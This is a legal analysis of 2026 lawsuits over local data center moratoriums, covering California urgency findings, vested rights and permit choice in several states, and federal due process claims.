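California's appeal courts had enforced this condition before any data center developer relied on it. In *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), the city had declared a current and immediate threat in its moratorium on new charter schools. It based the declaration on inquiries about opening schools and on its need to consider new regulations. The Court of Appeal held that these facts did not amount to such a threat and struck the ordinance down.

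The findings in *216 Sutter Bay Associates v. County of Sutter* (1997) were more specific. The county's board explained that development agreements about to take effect could radically alter the county's character before voters could act. A California judge decides independently, as a question of law, whether the facts stated in an ordinance could reasonably amount to an urgency. If they could, the judge does not decide whether they are true.

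### The Imperial County moratorium

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a 950,000-square-foot data center with 330 megawatts of capacity on 75 acres of industrial land next to a housing development. Its managing member, Sebastian Rucci, also represented it in court as its lawyer.

The county was fairly accommodating at first. According to Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (2026), data centers became a by-right use in the county's industrial zones in 2017. The planning department confirmed in September 2025 that the project was consistent with the zoning, and the supervisors approved a merger of the site's lots in April 2026. The company says it had spent more than $5 million on engineering and design in reliance on the county's confirmations.

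Residents and local officials fought the project for months. The City of Imperial, which borders the site, sued in December 2025 to challenge the project's grading permit. On June 16, 2026, all five supervisors voted for a 45-day moratorium and set up a committee to study zoning for data centers, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026). Six days later, the company petitioned for a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body carry out a legal duty or undo an unlawful act.

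Section 65858 is expressly for governments that are planning new rules, but they must show an urgent threat before they can freeze development. Rucci told Brennan (2026), in *Imperial County approved a massive data center. Then it changed its mind*, that moratoriums exist for "very specific emergencies" and are not a planning tool, which is only partly right as a reading of the statute.

The vote and the 45-day term met the statute's requirements, so the dispute was about the findings. In the June ordinance, No. 1616, the supervisors found that data centers were a by-right use and that the county had applications pending and expected more. They wrote that the county was "aware of concerns regarding adverse effects," including those of putting data centers near homes and schools. They also declared that issuing permits would pose a current and immediate threat, because permits "may result"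 in facilities that conflicted with the zoning changes under study.

The company argued that an awareness of concerns showed only that neighbors had complained, and that the supervisors had weakened their claim of an emergency by referring elsewhere in the ordinance to "potential harms." It also noted that the county let asphalt plants, cement works and fertilizer manufacturers build right up to the residential property line, while its own building would stand 191 feet from the nearest home. The comparison makes the supervisors' concern about proximity look selective, but it does not prove that a data center is harmless. Unlike an asphalt plant, the data center would need 330 megawatts of power.

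The company also made an argument about applications already under review, citing *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), in which the Court of Appeal held that section 65858 allows a government to suspend approvals but not to stop processing applications. This argument looks weaker, because Imperial County's ordinance withheld only final approval and let staff keep accepting and processing applications at the applicant's expense.

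On July 14, while the case was under way, the supervisors voted unanimously to extend the moratorium to a full year (inewsource, 2026). They also improved their findings. In the new ordinance, No. 1618, they wrote that permits "would result" in development that conflicted with the planned rules. They added that this development was imminent because several by-right applications were pending and staff would have to approve them administratively without a moratorium.

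### Why the court set the moratorium aside

Judge Jeffrey B. Jones heard the case on July 28. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* reported that the judge doubted the county's justification. On August 21, the court ruled against the county on both ordinances.

The county asked the court to take notice of the two ordinances and a fact sheet about its advisory committee. In the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), Jones accepted that these documents existed and contained what the county said they did, but not that every disputed statement in them was true. The outcome then depended on whether the findings, if true, would be sufficient.

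Jones held that Ordinance 1616 lacked the finding required by subdivision (c), that approvals would cause a threat to health, safety or welfare. The supervisors had found only a possible conflict with regulations they were still considering, which makes a use eligible for a moratorium under subdivision (a) but does not satisfy subdivision (c). Jones did not require the county to copy the statute word for word, but the ordinance, even read as a whole, did not connect approvals to such a threat.

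The ordinance also failed to specify whether the threat was noise, polluted air, a water shortage or something else. It mentioned concerns about homes and schools but did not explain how issuing the pending permits would create the threat. Jones compared the findings to those in *Huntington Park*, where inquiries and a wish to consider new rules had not been enough.

The July ordinance was a closer case. Jones assumed for the purposes of the decision that permits were imminent and that the resulting development would conflict with the planned rules. The supervisors had corrected the use of "may," which the company had emphasized, but they still referred only to "concerns" and "potential harms." A project that conflicts with a future zoning rule is not necessarily dangerous, and the supervisors had not explained why this one would be.

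Imperial County lost because it had not stated facts showing how the approvals threatened the public. Jones wrote that the problem was not the truth of the county's findings, and that the court would not have reweighed such facts if the county had stated them. Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, reported that the county "did not provide enough evidence" of a threat, which wrongly suggests that Jones weighed the county's evidence and found it insufficient.

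The county probably had evidence it could have cited. KPBS reported that the data center could use more electricity than the whole county did in 2024, along with about 750,000 gallons of water a day. The company had also sued the Imperial Irrigation District for access to 260 million gallons of river water a year, according to CP&DR, a California planning publication. The supervisors put none of these figures in the June ordinance. Including them would have given the court a specific harm to consider, though a judge could still have decided that heavy water use by an unbuilt data center was not an immediate threat.

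### What the order did, and the county's response

Jones ordered the county to set aside both ordinances and stop enforcing them, which ended the moratorium for every developer in the unincorporated county. The decision came two months after the petition, while the moratorium was due to last a year.

Jones refused, however, to order the county to process the company's applications under the zoning rules in force before the moratorium, because the company had not established facts that would justify such an order. Jones did not decide which rules governed the applications. Having ruled the findings defective, Jones also left several of the company's arguments undecided, including that the moratorium unfairly targeted the project and that it broke the deadlines in California's Permit Streamlining Act, which limits how long an agency can take over a complete application.

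The end of the moratorium did not clear the company to build. In a separate ruling reported at the start of September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt sided with the project's opponents and held that the county had illegally shielded the data center from state environmental review (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*).

The moratorium decision was formally tentative, and Jones told the company to draft the judgment that would put it into effect. The county did not announce an appeal. It said on August 28 that it respected the ruling and was reviewing its next steps (Imperial County, 2026). Three days later, it announced that staff were drafting a new moratorium to address the court's objections (Imperial County, 2026). Dodd reported on September 22 that the county was still working on it.

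Better drafting may not be enough, because once an interim ordinance has ended, Section 65858 lets a government adopt another only in response to different circumstances. The county could argue that an ordinance a court has set aside does not count as an earlier moratorium. Rucci's company would presumably reply that the county was trying to use the same dispute twice. The supervisors could also change the zoning rules through the ordinary procedure, with notice and hearings. They would not need to find that an emergency exists, but the process would be slower, and the company could argue that its pending applications were exempt.

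### Greene County, Missouri

In November 2026, a judge in Greene County, Missouri, which surrounds Springfield, denied an injunction to a limited liability company connected to the developer Trent Overhue, according to *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (Drew, 2026). The company had argued that the moratorium was harming its business and suggested that the moratorium was not legal.

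The disputed moratorium is the county's. Skalicky (2026) reported in *Springfield City Council considers a temporary pause on data center applications* that in June the city council considered a separate pause, which may explain why news coverage calls the dispute a Springfield case. It is not clear that the city is a defendant. A ruling on the county's moratorium would not automatically decide whether a city could impose one, because Missouri grants powers to cities and counties separately.

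By October, Overhue and associated companies were involved in four lawsuits in four counties, according to *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* (Drew, 2026). One was Webster County, next to Greene County. In May, its commissioners told residents that the county had no planning and zoning and had to stay within the authority that Missouri law gave it, according to *Commission* (Pickel, 2026). They adopted a six-month moratorium in June anyway. It covered solar, wind and battery projects as well as data centers, but it was not meant to stop projects already under construction, according to *County Adopts Six-Month Moratorium* (Whitehurst, 2026).

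The refusal of an injunction in Greene County does not establish that the county's moratorium is lawful. A judge can refuse an injunction because money could make up for lost business, without deciding whether the county had the power to impose the moratorium or followed the right procedure. If the company continues the suit, it can still ask for a final ruling on those questions. The moratorium stays in force in the meantime, which can be nearly as bad as losing for a developer with financing deadlines.

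### How much evidence a court demands

The California and Missouri judges were deciding different questions, so these cases don't show that California judges demand stronger evidence than Missouri judges. Jones made a final ruling on whether two ordinances met a statutory test. The Missouri judge had to decide whether to grant an injunction, and the company's request included a claim of business harm. Rucci's company did not have to prove irreparable harm to have the ordinances set aside.

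Even in California, Jones demanded a better explanation more than better evidence. Jones did not ask the supervisors for an engineering study or expert testimony, and promised not to second-guess any relevant facts they stated. A county that wrote two specific paragraphs about its water supply or electrical grid would have a much better chance in court than Imperial County did, even if the developer's experts disagreed.

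The result could easily have been different under a different statute. Imperial County acted mainly because new projects might be built before it finished writing its rules. Minnesota allows a city to adopt a moratorium to protect its planning process, and a study under way can justify one without proof of an immediate threat. Imperial County had a study under way, a committee to carry it out and a unanimous board, but California's urgency statute also required it to identify the danger.

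## Vested rights: whether the rules can change after a developer applies

Judge Jones's decision to set aside Imperial County's moratorium did not settle which zoning rules would govern the applications the developer had already filed. In most states, that depends on whether the developer has a vested right to finish the project under the old rules. A vested right holds even against a lawful, properly adopted moratorium, but it protects only that developer's project.

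In September 2026, a North Carolina judge exempted ECO TIP West's 750-megawatt data center from Chatham County's moratorium. Developers suing in Michigan, Georgia and Kentucky had less to rely on when the rules changed, and their states use different tests for vested rights.

### When a right vests

Buying industrial land does not give a company a right to keep the industrial zoning. The local government can change the zoning the next day, and having paid a high price for the land usually does not give the owner a claim. The law starts to protect the owner from such changes at some later point in the project, which varies by state.

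In Washington State, officials generally have to judge a complete building permit application under the rules in force on the day the company filed it, even if the company has not yet received the permit or started work. This gives developers certainty, but it also encourages the rush of applications that officials adopt moratoriums to prevent.

In most states, rights vest later. Under the usual common-law test, the owner must hold a valid permit and then spend substantial money or do substantial building work in good-faith reliance on it. An owner who rushes to pour a foundation because a ban is about to pass may fail the good-faith requirement. The test is especially hard on data center developers, who can spend years and millions of dollars on power studies, engineering and site preparation before they apply for a building permit.

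Michigan applies a strict version of the vested rights rule. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court required substantial work toward the actual use of the property and treated plans, surveys and the removal of old buildings as mere preparation. Michigan courts generally look for a building permit and the start of construction. They make an exception for bad faith, under which a judge can disregard a zoning change that officials made mainly to improve their position in a lawsuit. The state's Court of Appeals discussed this exception in *Landon Holdings v. Grattan Township* (2003).

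Georgia law is much more favorable to developers. Officials must usually consider a proper permit application under the zoning in force when the company filed it. A company can also gain a vested right before it applies, but *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981) requires the owner to have spent substantial sums in reliance on the existing zoning ordinance and on officials' assurances that a permit would probably follow.

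Kentucky's rule is less clear because its courts have decided fewer modern cases. The state's zoning statute lets an owner continue a lawful use that predates new rules, but that does not help a company whose site is still empty. Otherwise, Kentucky courts seem to follow the majority approach, which requires a developer to have a permit and to have substantially relied on it.

North Carolina also has the common-law test, but its legislature has added several protections that apply earlier, and ECO TIP West used nearly all of them. Tennessee has a vesting statute too. DC BLOX relied on it in a suit against Nashville, which a federal judge largely dismissed in October, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*.

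### ECO TIP West's project in Chatham County

ECO TIP West owns more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, an area that Chatham County and the state have promoted for heavy industry. On June 18, 2018, the county commissioners rezoned the data center property and other megasite parcels to heavy industrial so that the megasite could qualify for a state program that certifies land as ready for industrial development. ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) also traces the heavy industrial zoning to 1969 and describes the 2018 vote as an update. The county's ordinance allowed "data processing, hosting and related services" in that zone by right if the site had public water and sewer.

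The company began preparing the site in 2022. The county issued permits to demolish an old industrial plant, grade the land, build a retaining wall and control stormwater. The state approved a water main, a driveway and other work. The company attached invoices totaling $11,313,768 to its complaint.

In October 2025 ECO TIP needed the county to confirm the zoning in writing because Duke Energy, the electric utility, wanted proof that a data center was allowed on the site. Duke had placed the project in its queue for large new customers. On October 29 ECO TIP's lawyer, Patrick Bradshaw, emailed the county attorney that the project would lose its place without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon.

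The county issued a document the same day stating that unless the property connected to public water and sewer, a data center on the site needed a special use permit, which officials can refuse. On October 30 the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site. The county's planning director, Jason Sullivan, then issued an addendum stating that the data center was a by-right use.

Less than three months later, on January 20, 2026, the commissioners added a data center moratorium to the agenda at the start of a regular meeting and asked whether it would raise legal concerns. County Manager Bryan Thompson said it would not unless there were active applications or projects that it could affect, and added, "We don't have that presently." ECO TIP called this incorrect, because one of its managers had explained the project to Thompson by phone in October. Thompson may have been right about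 applications, since the company had not yet filed its site plan, but his answer also covered projects.

The commissioners set a public hearing for February 11, five days before their next regular meeting. At 3:09 that afternoon, ECO TIP applied for review of its site plan. At the hearing, its representatives told the commissioners about the October documents, the spending and the new application, and asked them to treat the project as exempt. Twelve speakers supported the moratorium and four opposed it. The commissioners then voted unanimously to stop permitting data centers for up to a year, without discussing ECO TIP's request.

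A week later, a county planner removed the site plan from the agenda of the Appearance Commission, which was due to review it. On March 2, ECO TIP wrote to ask again for an exemption and included a list of its permits and records of its spending. The county attorney replied on March 17 that the Planning Department had reviewed the letter and found that the project was not exempt, but gave no reasons.

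Chatham County (2026) announced that its moratorium covered data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines in unincorporated areas. On its web page *Data Center Moratorium*, the county cited possible effects on infrastructure, water use, energy demand, noise and pollution, and said it wanted time to study them before allowing any projects. These are ordinary reasons for a moratorium, but they do not address whether the county had already allowed this project. The county had not yet filed a response in court when North State Journal covered the suit in the spring.

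### The October document and the $11 million

ECO TIP's most ambitious claim was that its right vested as soon as the county issued the October document. Under section 160D-108 of North Carolina's General Statutes, once a county has issued a development permit for a use, it cannot apply an amended land-use rule to that use without the owner's written consent. The owner does not have to show that it spent money in reliance on the permit. If ECO TIP was right, the project had been protected since October 30, 2025, and the county could not apply the moratorium or any stricter rules that followed.

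This depends on whether the document was a permit. ECO TIP calls it the "Zoning Permit," and it carried a permit number. But the county titled it a "Zoning Interpretation," and Sullivan called it a "zoning compliance letter" in an addendum. Under state law, a development permit is a written approval that a developer must have before starting development. The county could argue that ECO TIP did not need this document to start development and had requested it to satisfy Duke Energy. Bradshaw had asked by email for a "zoning verification letter."

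ECO TIP also argued that the interpretation became final because nobody appealed it within 30 days. That would make it hard for the county to claim later that the 2025 ordinance had never allowed data centers on the site. It is less clear that a final interpretation prevents the county from amending the ordinance.

The company had a second argument that avoided some of this difficulty. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, North Carolina's moratorium statute, section 160D-107, exempts projects with an outstanding building permit and development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums "in good-faith reliance on a prior valid development approval." ECO TIP could rely on its grading, demolition and stormwater permits as well as the October document, and it plainly had spent a substantial sum. Its common-law claim rested on much the same facts.

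The county's best reply would be that ECO TIP spent the money preparing a site that would suit almost any large factory. ECO TIP describes the site as an industrial park meant to attract manufacturers, and a grading permit allows only grading. The company obtained most of the listed permits in 2022 and 2023, before Duke Energy finished studying the data center's power needs in January 2025. ECO TIP says it did the work for the data center from the start and kept spending after October 2025, but it does not give a separate figure for the later spending.

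Still, the statute defines development to include demolition, excavation and grading, so site preparation counts for more in North Carolina than it would in Michigan. The company also had approvals for the work it did.

### Permit choice

North Carolina also has a permit choice law. If a government changes its rules after a developer applies for a permit but before officials decide, the developer may choose which version applies. A company with a pending application can therefore keep the old rules, even if it has spent nothing beyond the cost of applying.

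Under section 160D-107, if a developer filed a complete application before the moratorium took effect, permit choice applies "when permit processing resumes." On a natural reading, the county may hold the application for the year the moratorium lasts, but must then judge it under the earlier rules if the developer prefers them to the new ordinance.

ECO TIP disagreed, citing a sentence in the permit choice law under which an applicant who chooses the old rules does not have to await the outcome of the amendment. The company said the law would be meaningless if a county could make it wait anyway. That claim is overstated, because the right to use the old rules would still have considerable value after a year's delay. A court would also have to explain what "resumes" meant if processing had never stopped.

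ECO TIP filed its application a few hours before the vote, with a body that the company itself said could neither deny the plan nor require changes. The company also complained that the zoning ordinance did not require this review, which weakened its claim that the application sought a permit the project needed. ECO TIP answered that county staff had told it to apply and had said the review was a required step.

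### The attack on the moratorium as a whole

The claims about vested rights and permit choice would have protected only ECO TIP's project. The company also asked the court to declare the moratorium void for everyone, arguing that the county had not met the conditions in section 160D-107.

A North Carolina moratorium must contain four statements. The county has to:

- describe the problem, the alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate;
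- list the approvals it is suspending and explain how suspending them will help;
- give an end date and justify the length;
- set out what it will do during the moratorium, and when.

The moratorium's length must also be reasonable, though the statute sets no maximum. If someone challenges the moratorium, the county must show that it met the procedural requirements.

ECO TIP's best point was that the ordinance stated only that the county had looked for alternative solutions "but found none," without naming any or explaining why they would fail. A judge who read the statute as strictly as Jones read California's could well have found this insufficient. The company also objected to the schedule, which allowed four months for study and six to eight months to amend the zoning text. It said the county could amend the text in less than 90 days, although that would leave little time for study.

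Another of ECO TIP's arguments looks much weaker. The company said the county had mistakenly imposed a moratorium on "new zoning regulation" when the statute allows moratoriums only on development approvals. But under the full sentence, which the company quotes later in its complaint, the moratorium will expire by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]." In context, the phrase describes when the moratorium ends. Another section applies the moratorium to all development approvals, as the statute requires.

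The company's down-zoning claim could matter more in the long run. Under section 160D-601, a local government may not "initiate" or enact a zoning change that reduces the permitted uses of land unless every affected owner consents in writing. ECO TIP argued that the moratorium initiated such a change because the county planned to use the year to remove data centers from the list of by-right uses. If a court agreed, North Carolina counties could rarely use a moratorium to prepare tighter rules for industrial land, which is the main reason to adopt one. A narrower reading would permit the moratorium but let owners challenge the new rules once the county passed them.

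A North Carolina court must order a local government to pay a developer's attorney's fees if the developer shows that the government violated the permit choice law or a clear legal limit on its authority. ECO TIP asked for these fees and for damages on a federal due process claim.

### What the September order did

The judge ruled for ECO TIP about five months after it sued. The headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes an exemption, while the summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium. The headline is more precise, and the two are consistent if the judge rejected the moratorium only as applied to this project. ECO TIP would not have needed an exemption if the judge had voided the whole moratorium, so the order is best read as exempting ECO TIP and leaving the moratorium in place for others.

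The judge may not have accepted every theory in the complaint. An exemption based on the $11 million would help other North Carolina developers who have already cleared and graded their sites. If the judge instead relied on the October document, companies with much smaller budgets could benefit, because many landowners ask for letters confirming their zoning. Either way, a trial judge's order does not bind other courts in the state.

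The ground for ECO TIP's exemption also matters after the moratorium ends, because an exempt project can still face a dispute over the permanent rules that replace it. A declaration that the company has a vested right would settle whether the moratorium and the permanent rules apply to its project.

The county does not appear to have announced an appeal. A party in North Carolina normally has 30 days after a final judgment to appeal, so the deadline has probably passed if the September order ended the case. If ECO TIP's claim for damages is still pending, the county may be able to appeal later.

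Chatham's leaders still want to restrict data centers. On October 28, Amanda Robertson, the chair of the county commissioners, spoke at an event that called on Governor Josh Stein to impose a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The commissioners have since held a public hearing on how to deal with data center development (Stuckey, December 1, 2026, *Chatham County Roundup*). Any new rule that removes data centers from the by-right list would invite another down-zoning claim, this time from owners who had no $11 million project.

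Officials in neighboring Lee County and its county seat, Sanford, declined to adopt a moratorium, warned that one would create a "legal quagmire," and updated their development rules instead, according to Michaels and Chen (2026). Lee County later told residents that no moratorium could stop a data center project already under way there, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026). Elsewhere in the region, however, Harnett County and the town of Apex adopted one-year moratoriums in 2026, and Cary adopted one for 18 months.

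### Raeden's application in Gibraltar, Michigan

Raeden applied in February 2026 to build a 100-megawatt data center on the site of the former McLouth Steel plant in Gibraltar. On March 9 the city adopted a moratorium. Raeden and the landowner, Cal Realty, say the zoning already permitted the project and the city adopted the moratorium "specifically to suspend or defeat review" of their application (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*).

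Raeden's vested rights claim is weak under the ordinary Michigan test. Raeden had no building permit and had not started construction. The money it spent on designs and its application would count as preparation under *Dawley*, however large the sum.

The accusation about the city's motive is more useful because Michigan has a bad-faith exception. The moratorium came only a few weeks after the application, and residents had protested against the project, which supports the accusation. But cities often learn that their rules are inadequate when somebody applies to build something new, and Gibraltar may have wanted to write noise standards before approving 35 backup diesel generators. The exception also grew out of cases in which officials changed the zoning to defeat a lawsuit. Gibraltar acted before Raeden had sued, so a judge would have to extend the exception to cover attempts to defeat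 an application.

Raeden also makes arguments that do not require a vested right. It says the city amended its zoning ordinance by resolution, which the city charter does not authorize. It also says the moratorium violates the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act by excluding data centers from every zone. The act limits total bans on a land use, but a developer generally has to show a need for that use in the area. Gibraltar could answer that a temporary halt is not a total ban.

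The argument about the resolution may be Raeden's best. If the city used the wrong procedure, the old zoning remains in force and the city must review the application under it. Raeden would then get most of what a vested right would have given it, unless Gibraltar adopted a proper ordinance first. Oladimeji's account gives only the company's side, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

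### Shadowbox Studios' assurances in DeKalb County, Georgia

Shadowbox Studios sued DeKalb County for $30 million on August 7, 2026. The company claims that county officials told it for three years it could build a data center on its land off Moreland Avenue, and that it spent millions of dollars developing the property. The county then adopted a moratorium and kept extending it, most recently until at least September 30, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026).

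The headline's word "approved" makes the company's case sound stronger than it is. The company's main evidence is an email from the county's planning department. The planners acknowledged that the 2015 zoning ordinance did not list data centers, but said they interpreted the use as closest to communications, which the two industrial districts would allow "by right." The county commissioners never approved that statement, and they voted for a moratorium two years later.

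Georgia is one of the few states where an email like this might be enough, because *Barker* protects an owner who spends heavily while relying on the existing zoning and officials' assurances. Shadowbox does not have to prove that it held a permit, but it must show that the assurance concerned a permit it was likely to get and that it spent the money because of that assurance.

The county's most obvious defense is that its planners had no authority to promise a use that the ordinance did not allow. Under a Georgia statute, a public body is not bound by what its officers do outside their powers, and everyone who deals with them is expected to know those limits. The case may therefore depend on whether a judge sees the email as an interpretation of the ordinance or as a mistake. Planning staff have to interpret an ordinance when it does not mention a new kind of building, and treating a data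 center as a communications facility is not absurd. But if the judge decides that the ordinance clearly excluded data centers, Shadowbox could not use the email to gain a right that the ordinance did not grant.

A vested right also usually entitles a developer to a permit, not money, so Shadowbox will need another legal basis for $30 million, such as an uncompensated taking. No court appears to have ruled on the suit. DeKalb County could face similar claims from other companies. Commissioner Nicole Massiah told WSB-TV she had suspected for months that officials were making such promises in writing.

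### The development plan in Cave City, Kentucky

Kentucky Industrial Alliance submitted plans to Cave City for a 600-acre, 1.2-gigawatt data center campus. The city passed a one-year moratorium days later, according to the law firm Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*. The company has filed two lawsuits, and the litigation also challenges the city's earlier annexation of the property.

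In North Carolina, the permit choice law would give the company a good argument for keeping the old rules, though perhaps not for an immediate decision. Kentucky has no comparable rule that clearly helps the company. Its plan had been on file for a few days, with no approval and no construction, so a court applying the usual common-law test would probably find that the company had no vested right.

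The company's claim about missing notice and hearings is therefore more promising. Its challenge to the annexation could also help, because if a judge voided the annexation, the land would lie outside the city limits and the city's moratorium would presumably no longer apply. The company would then be subject to whatever rules govern land there. Napoli Shkolnik does not report how Cave City has answered, and neither suit appears to have produced a ruling.

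### What each developer held when the rules changed

The table applies each state's test to all four developers, as if each had proposed its project there. Only ECO TIP's result in North Carolina comes from a court. The rest are estimates based on what the companies say they had, which the local governments may dispute.

| What the developer held | North Carolina | Michigan | Georgia | Kentucky |
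|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO TIP West: written confirmation of by-right use, permits for site work, over $11 million spent | Exempt from the moratorium | Doubtful, because demolition and grading may count only as preparation | Probably protected by spending and official assurances | Doubtful without a building permit |
| Raeden: a pending application | Probably keeps the old rules, but may have to wait for the moratorium to end | Not protected unless the city acted in bad faith | Probably protected if the application was complete and met the zoning | Probably not protected |
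| Shadowbox Studios: an email from planners, millions spent | Doubtful, because an email may not be a development approval | Not protected | Possibly protected, if the planners had authority to interpret the ordinance as they did | Probably not protected |
| Kentucky Industrial Alliance: a development plan filed days earlier | Probably keeps the old rules if the plan was a complete application, but may have to wait | Not protected | Possibly protected, depending on the kind of application | Probably not protected |

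A developer's chances can depend as much on which state it chose as on how far its project had advanced. Raeden would have a stronger claim in any of the other states, except perhaps Kentucky. Shadowbox has the least paperwork of the four developers but is suing in the state whose law is most favorable to it.

The amount spent matters less than developers' public statements suggest. A court will ask what the developer spent the money on and which approval it was relying on at the time. ECO TIP could point to more than 20 county, city and state approvals, many of them for physical work it had carried out. If it had spent the same $11 million on land and consultants, its case for an exemption would have been much harder to make, even in North Carolina.

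Local governments can avoid much of this litigation by checking their files before they vote. Chatham County's planning department had confirmed ECO TIP's zoning in writing less than three months before Thompson told the commissioners that the county had no active projects. The commissioners could have exempted that site and kept the moratorium everywhere else, which seems to be roughly the outcome of the September order.

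Lowell, Massachusetts, reached a similar result by agreement. In March 2026, its city council unanimously passed a 360-day ban on building or expanding data centers, and Markley, which already ran a data center there, sued. The settlement let Markley go ahead with the expansion plans it had made before the moratorium, according to GBH (2026).

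## Due process: what property the developer had to lose

ECO TIP West won its exemption in state court, under state statutes. A developer that claims a vested right can also sue in federal court under Section 1983, arguing that a city took the right away without due process. DC BLOX made this argument against Nashville in August 2026. By October 7, a federal judge had denied an injunction and dismissed most or all of the suit, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what property it was claiming.

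The Fourteenth Amendment bars states, and therefore their cities and counties, from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law." A developer must show that the government deprived it of a property interest, meaning a legal entitlement that usually comes from state law. It must also show either that the government failed to give notice and a hearing (procedural due process) or that the decision was so arbitrary that no procedure could have justified it (substantive due process). Both claims fail without a property interest, even if the council acted hastily or with hostility.

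### When a permit counts as property

The leading case on property interests is *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A state university in Wisconsin declined to rehire David Roth, an assistant professor, when his one-year contract ran out. The Supreme Court held that Roth had no property interest in a second year because nothing in state law or the contract promised one. To have a property interest in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and merely wanting or expecting it is not enough. Midpage's *Infinium Builders LLC v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville & Davidson County* (2025) lists *Roth* among the authorities in another builder's suit against Nashville.

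Like Roth, an applicant for a permit often has only a hope of getting it, because officials may refuse after weighing the merits. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, applied this rule strictly in *EJS Properties v. City of Toledo* (2012). A developer wanted to rezone a site for a charter school, and alleged that the city council rejected the rezoning after a councilman asked for $100,000 for a retirement fund. The court held that, despite the alleged demand, the developer had no property interest in the rezoning because the council had discretion to refuse it.

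A by-right applicant has a stronger claim, because the staff's duty to issue the permit can amount to an entitlement. But a moratorium changes the standards before the city issues the permit. The applicant then has to show that the old standards still bind the city, and the Constitution does not itself require that. A federal judge therefore has to decide much the same vested rights question that a state judge would.

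### Why a city council need not hear each owner

A developer with a property interest may still have no right to a hearing of its own, because a moratorium is usually legislation. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court allowed Colorado to raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing from the owners. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers many people, hearing from each of them is impractical, and that they protect themselves through their power over those who make it.

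The Court had reached the opposite result in *Londoner v. City of Denver* (1908). There the city charged particular owners for paving a street, and the Court held that they had a right to argue their objections in person.

A moratorium on every data center in a city looks like the Colorado tax increase, but a developer can try to show that it was really a decision about one project. The Sixth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Nasierowski Brothers Investment Co. v. City of Sterling Heights* (1991). The city council had changed a zoning proposal after the public hearing, which blocked one company's planned building, and the court held that the city owed the company notice and a chance to be heard. The case is probably the most useful precedent for DC BLOX, but the company in *Nasierowski* had first established that its interest in the old zoning was vested.

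When the Constitution requires a hearing, courts use *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government must provide. They weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. In a land-use dispute, an appeal to a zoning board and then to a court is often enough.

### What counts as arbitrary

Federal judges are reluctant to hear substantive due process claims about land, since almost every disappointed applicant thinks the refusal was arbitrary. Under *Euclid*, a developer challenging an ordinance must show that it has no substantial relation to public health, safety or welfare. For the acts of individual officials, the Supreme Court asked in *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), a case about a fatal police chase, whether the conduct "shocks the conscience." In zoning disputes, the Sixth Circuit generally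 asks whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, meaning it had no rational basis. Developers rarely meet any of these tests.

*City of Cuyahoga Falls v. Buckeye Community Hope Foundation* (2003) is the Supreme Court case closest to a stalled data center permit. A nonprofit developer planned low-income apartments in an Ohio city, and the city council approved the site plan. Residents then petitioned for a referendum on the approval, and the city engineer refused to issue building permits until the vote. Ohio's highest court later held the referendum invalid, and the developer got its permits. The US Supreme Court still rejected the developer's substantive due process claim. It held that the engineer's refusal was not arbitrary, because the city charter suspended the approval until the vote.

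Nashville's permit staff were in a similar position after July 21. The council had passed an ordinance requiring them to stop, and a developer would struggle to show that obeying it was irrational, even if a court later found that the ordinance did not apply to the project.

### The site beside the zoo

DC BLOX, an Atlanta company with 23 data centers in operation or development, has a site in Grassmere Park, next to the Nashville Zoo. Bavto (2026), in *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*, describes a single-story building of 69,200 square feet with 10 megawatts of capacity. That is less than a hundredth of the capacity RCM Hill planned in Texas. Techstrong.it, however, reports that the company plans two data centers on the land. DC BLOX estimates the investment at more than $700 million, according to WPLN News' *Why Nashville will struggle to block the DC BLOX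 data center* (2026).

The zoo feared that noise would disturb its animals, which include endangered clouded leopards. More than 500,000 people signed its petition. Two environmental groups warned that noise and light could also harm the endangered Nashville crayfish, which lives in nearby streams. DC BLOX said it had made commitments on noise, pollution and energy costs after meeting Mayor Freddie O'Connell and the zoo's leaders. O'Connell called the company's account of that meeting "wishful thinking."

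Vesting depends on timing, so the order of events in June and July matters. DC BLOX applied for a building permit in June, before it owned the land. On July 7, hundreds of people lined up to speak to the Metro Council, and nearly 200 of them supported new rules for data centers. The company bought the property on July 16, according to Axios' *DC Blox closes on property near Nashville zoo* (2026). It paid $23 million for 23.49 acres. The company's attorney, Doug Sloan, said it had also filed a new permit application as the owner.

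Five days after the purchase, on July 21, the council unanimously approved the moratorium, which paused all data center permits until December 1. *Metro Council Approves Data Center Regulations, Moratorium* (Akers, 2026) reports that the council also approved permanent regulations, which restrict data centers near zoos, schools, parks and daycares and do not allow one on the DC BLOX site. The regulations were the greater threat to the project because they had no end date, while the moratorium would delay it for a little over four months.

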